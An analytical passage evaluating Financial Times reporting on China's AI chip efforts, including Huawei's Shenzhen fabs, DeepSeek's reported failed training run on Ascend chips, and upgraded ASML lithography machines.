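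### Blacklisted companies in March 2023

Olcott and Qianer Liu reported in March 2023 that Chinese AI companies on the US blacklist still had access to advanced Nvidia chips, five months after Washington widened the export controls. Their sources included unnamed employees of one of the companies, according to ForkLog's *Media*. Employees are well placed to know what hardware they use, but they may also want to play down the harm from sanctions.

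The OECD's database of AI incidents lists the story as *Chinese AI Firms Circumvent US Chip Export Controls via Third Parties* (2023). The entry's AI-generated summary goes too far in calling the practice a violation of export control law. The rules restricted the sale of chips but not remote use of chips owned by someone else, so some of the access was probably legal. The Commerce Department's later proposal on cloud customers addressed this gap, so Washington evidently believed it existed. That supports the story's general claim but not the details about any one company.

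Liu also covered the blacklist itself for the FT. Earlier that month, Sevastopulo and Liu (2023) explained in *US adds two dozen Chinese groups to trade blacklist* that a listing in effect stops American companies from supplying a group with US technology. Liu later moved to The Information, an American technology news site, and won the SOPA award for which Olcott was a finalist. Olcott's entry consisted entirely of work from 2024, so Liu had probably changed jobs by the end of that year.

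### Three chip plants in Shenzhen

In early May 2025 the FT reported that Huawei was the main company behind three chip plants in Guanlan, a district of Shenzhen. Huawei has one of them. TrendForce, a market research firm, named the companies at the other two as SiCarrier, which came out of a Huawei laboratory, and SwaySure. The Asia Business Daily's account of the FT report said that neither of these two plants formally belongs to Huawei, and described one owner as an equipment maker and the other as a state-owned producer of memory chips.

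The satellite images, from the American company Planet Labs, show that by April 2025 large factories stood on land where construction had started in 2022. The images don't show who controls the factories, so for that the FT relied on "multiple people familiar with the matter". The buildings share a distinctive style, but this is weak evidence of a common owner, since neighbours in an industrial district may hire the same architect.

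The reporters also went to Guanlan. heise online's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer* credited the story to "on-site inspections" and described Huawei's own plant as already in operation. OODA Loop's *Satellite images reveal Huawei’s advanced chip production line in China* reproduces the FT's more cautious opening, which describes a production line that Huawei "is building" and visits "near the locations". The second phrase probably means that nobody from the paper got inside.

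heise online noted that rumours of Huawei's involvement in five chip plants had circulated since 2023. It is much less certain what the plants can produce. In December 2025 the research firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Mate 80 Pro Max and found that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, had made the phone's main processor with an improved version of its manufacturing process. Bloomberg Government's *China’s Huawei, SMIC Make Progress With Chips, Report Finds* (2025) describes SMIC as Huawei's manufacturing partner. Seven months after the Shenzhen story, Huawei apparently still needed SMIC for its best phone chip. The finding does not contradict the FT, because a new chip plant usually takes a year or more to produce reliably, but it does not support the idea that Huawei had become a major chip manufacturer itself, which some of the experts cited by TrendForce had doubted from the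 start.

### DeepSeek's failed training run

Olcott's most consequential chip story, written with Zijing Wu, appeared in August 2025. After DeepSeek released R1 that January, Chinese authorities encouraged it to train the successor, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips rather than Nvidia's. DeepSeek kept running into technical faults and never completed a successful training run on the Ascend chips, even with a team of Huawei engineers on site to help. It went back to Nvidia's chips for training and kept the Ascend chips for inference. The FT cited three people with knowledge of the matter, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek reportedly urged by Chinese authorities to train new model on Huawei*.

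The FT's story had three sources, more than many such stories have, but only one told the paper that the failure was a main reason why DeepSeek missed its planned May launch. SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek R2 model release reportedly held back by faulty Huawei chips* (2025) attributes the same account to three people who spoke to Reuters. Reuters had almost certainly summarised the FT's story, as news agencies often do, and SiliconANGLE mistook the FT's sources for the agency's own.

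In June, The Information had already blamed the delay on a shortage of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with the export controls, as TechNode (2025) reported. The Information's sources added that Liang Wenfeng was unhappy with R2's performance. These accounts are compatible, since a developer that cannot train on Ascend needs more Nvidia chips and a shortage hurts it more. The failed run probably contributed to the delay, but the evidence that it was the main cause is weak.

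Outlets also differed on when the government made its request. SiliconANGLE placed it after President Donald Trump's ban on H20 exports in April 2025. If so, DeepSeek would have had only a few weeks to switch chips, fail and miss a May launch. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues* put the request after R1's release in January, which leaves enough time for the FT's version of events.

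The same chips failed at training but worked for inference. In training, thousands of chips each process some of the data, then combine their results and update the model before any can continue. Slow connections keep them all waiting, and one faulty chip can halt the run. Inference, which means answering a user's question, takes far fewer chips, and if one fails, the system can send the question elsewhere.

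The FT's story described the faults that hurt training most, which were unstable performance, slow links between chips and weaknesses in CANN, Huawei's software for programming them. Epoch AI, a research group, also found that Nvidia's NVLink was more than ten times as fast as the standard connection on the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip in 2025. Huawei had developed a faster connection of its own in response. Ritwik Gupta, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told the FT that Huawei was having "growing pains" and that leading models trained on its chips were "a matter of time".

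A week after the story, DeepSeek released V3.1 and said it had designed the model's number format for "soon-to-be-released next-generation domestic chips", as Fortune (2025) reported. The format, UE8M0, uses all eight bits for the exponent, so it can store only powers of two, which are useful for scaling blocks of other eight-bit numbers. The 910C could not process eight-bit numbers of this type directly, according to The Decoder. DeepSeek therefore had good reason to wait for a better Huawei chip, which fits the FT's story, although DeepSeek did not mention a failed run in its announcement.

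#### What V4 adds

DeepSeek does not seem to have released a model called R2. In April 2026 it previewed its next generation, V4, in two sizes, V4-Pro and the much smaller V4-Flash. Hours later, Huawei said DeepSeek had used Huawei chips for part of V4-Flash's training, Baptista reported for Reuters. This is the best evidence that DeepSeek's position had changed since the R2 attempt.

Huawei's claim is also vague, since neither company appears to have published how the work was split between Huawei's chips and Nvidia's. According to DeepLearning.AI's article *DeepSeek made its upcoming 4.0 model available for performance testing*, an unnamed US official had told Reuters before the release that DeepSeek trained V4 on Nvidia's most advanced chips. Both claims could be true if Huawei's share was small. Both also suited the people who made them, since Huawei wants to sell chips and a US official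 may want to show that the export controls need tightening. The South China Morning Post reported that Huawei had "fully adapted" its systems to V4 for inference, but that the most advanced Chinese models still needed American chips for training.

DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), shows that its engineers were working on both Nvidia and Ascend chips. On both, they tested a method that spreads a model's experts across many chips and computes while data is still moving between them. It made ordinary inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as a strong conventional version. Jobs such as reinforcement learning rollouts, in which a model still in training writes answers for the system to grade, ran up to 1.96 times as fast.

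Rollouts are part of training, but the chips that produce them are doing inference. Huawei's chips could therefore have contributed to V4-Flash's training without doing the kind of work they had failed at in 2025. The claim about V4-Flash is too vague to rule this out.

Better evidence that Ascend chips could handle training itself came later in 2026. A group that included Huawei said it had post-trained V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. The news came from the Shenzhen city government, which is not a neutral party, but a technical paper from July, *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), apparently covers the same work. The group did "full-parameter" post-training, which adjusts all of a model's parameters instead of adding a small set of new ones.

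Post-training refines a model that already works, and it usually needs far less computation than pre-training. DeepSeek pre-trained V4-Pro on 33tn tokens. So the result does not show that DeepSeek could have pre-trained R2 on Ascend. However, the 910C was already Huawei's best chip when the R2 attempt failed. If DeepSeek was using it, the attempt more likely failed because of immature software, poor connections between chips and inexperience than because the chip was fundamentally unable to train a model.

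#### Live traffic on the Ascend 950

On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek published the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Ascend chips, and said that Ascend 950 hardware was already serving a large volume of live traffic. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), requests over a two-hour period averaged about 98,000 input tokens, and half of them received the first token of an answer within 277 milliseconds. Answers then arrived at about 138 tokens per second.

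The 277-millisecond response time is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the input was text that the system had already processed and cached. *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), from the Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网), gives the cached share as 97.2 per cent, which leaves an average of about 2,800 new tokens per request for the chips to process. A high share is not suspicious, since long conversations and coding sessions produce a lot of repeated text, but the chips would need longer than 277 milliseconds to process 98,000 new tokens.

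All of this concerns inference, so it does not contradict a failed training run. It supports Olcott and Wu's other claim, that DeepSeek kept Ascend chips for inference. The Ascend 950 is also newer than any chip DeepSeek could have used for R2, so it is weak evidence of what went wrong in early 2025.

Neither DeepSeek nor Huawei has confirmed the failed run, but neither would gain from publicising an early failure, so their silence counts for little against the story. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, argue that the companies need each other, because Huawei has no leading AI lab to prove its chips on and DeepSeek cannot buy the computing power it needs. They expect DeepSeek to run mainly on Huawei's technology by 2028, or even 2027. The failed run very likely happened, since three sources described it, the technical details make sense and DeepSeek's later choices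 fit them.

### Older ASML machines

On 19 December 2025 Olcott reported that Chinese factories had upgraded older chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML and were using them to make advanced chips for phones and AI. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* lists her as the only author. OODA Loop's *China boosts AI chip output by upgrading older ASML machines* reproduces her opening paragraphs, in which she attributes the claim to "people familiar with the matter" without saying how many.

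The machines do lithography, the step that prints a circuit onto silicon, using deep ultraviolet light (DUV). ASML's newest machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), which has a much shorter wavelength and prints finer lines. Export controls keep all the EUV machines and the most advanced DUV ones out of China. A factory can still print very fine patterns with DUV in several passes, but each pass has to line up almost perfectly with the one before. A small improvement in alignment can therefore produce noticeably more working chips from the same machine.

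Tom's Hardware named SMIC among the factories involved and said the upgrades were meant to improve alignment, stability and speed. It also judged that no upgrade would make a DUV machine as good as an EUV one. The teardown of Huawei's phone, published eight days before Olcott's story, is consistent with her claim, since TechInsights found that SMIC had made "incremental but meaningful" progress. But SMIC could have made that progress with better manufacturing recipes on unmodified machines, and a finished chip can't show whether the machines were upgraded.

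The headline went further and said that the upgrades had raised China's output of AI chips. Huawei's shipments did rise. SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published Shan and Patel's article, estimated them at 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. But Huawei had also obtained more than 2.9mn Ascend dies, the pieces of silicon inside the finished chips, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in breach of the export controls. A 910C contains two dies and the older 910B one, so the two years' shipments needed only about 2mn to 2.2mn dies, all of which could in principle have come from TSMC. The rise in shipments is therefore not evidence that Chinese factories were producing more.

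China is also trying to replace the machines altogether. A state-backed company in Shanghai has begun manufacturing its own DUV machines, according to The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools*. Olcott and Wu reported that Huawei was coordinating the national effort, investing in suppliers and helping them get their equipment into factories such as SMIC's. Most of their sources were again anonymous, but Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, said on the record that Huawei was "playing a project management role". The main Chinese machine still needed German lenses, as TNW's *China’s answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports* reported.

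### Olcott and Wu's joint bylines

Wu reported for Bloomberg and spent a decade in investment before joining the FT to cover technology in Asia. Wu had joined by February 2025, and probably a little earlier, since Wu and Olcott shared a byline on the DeepSeek article of 24 January. Both reporters therefore already had experience of what investors want to know, Olcott from her research at TS Lombard and Wu from working in investment.

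The two certainly wrote three stories together: the January 2025 article on DeepSeek's rise, the R2 report that August and an undated story on Huawei and lithography. The true number is almost certainly higher, because other outlets tend to credit the newspaper rather than its reporters, as several did with the Shenzhen story. Olcott wrote the Liang profile and the ASML story alone.

A search found no story from 2026 that either of them clearly wrote alone. Their lithography report may date from that year, but it was joint work.
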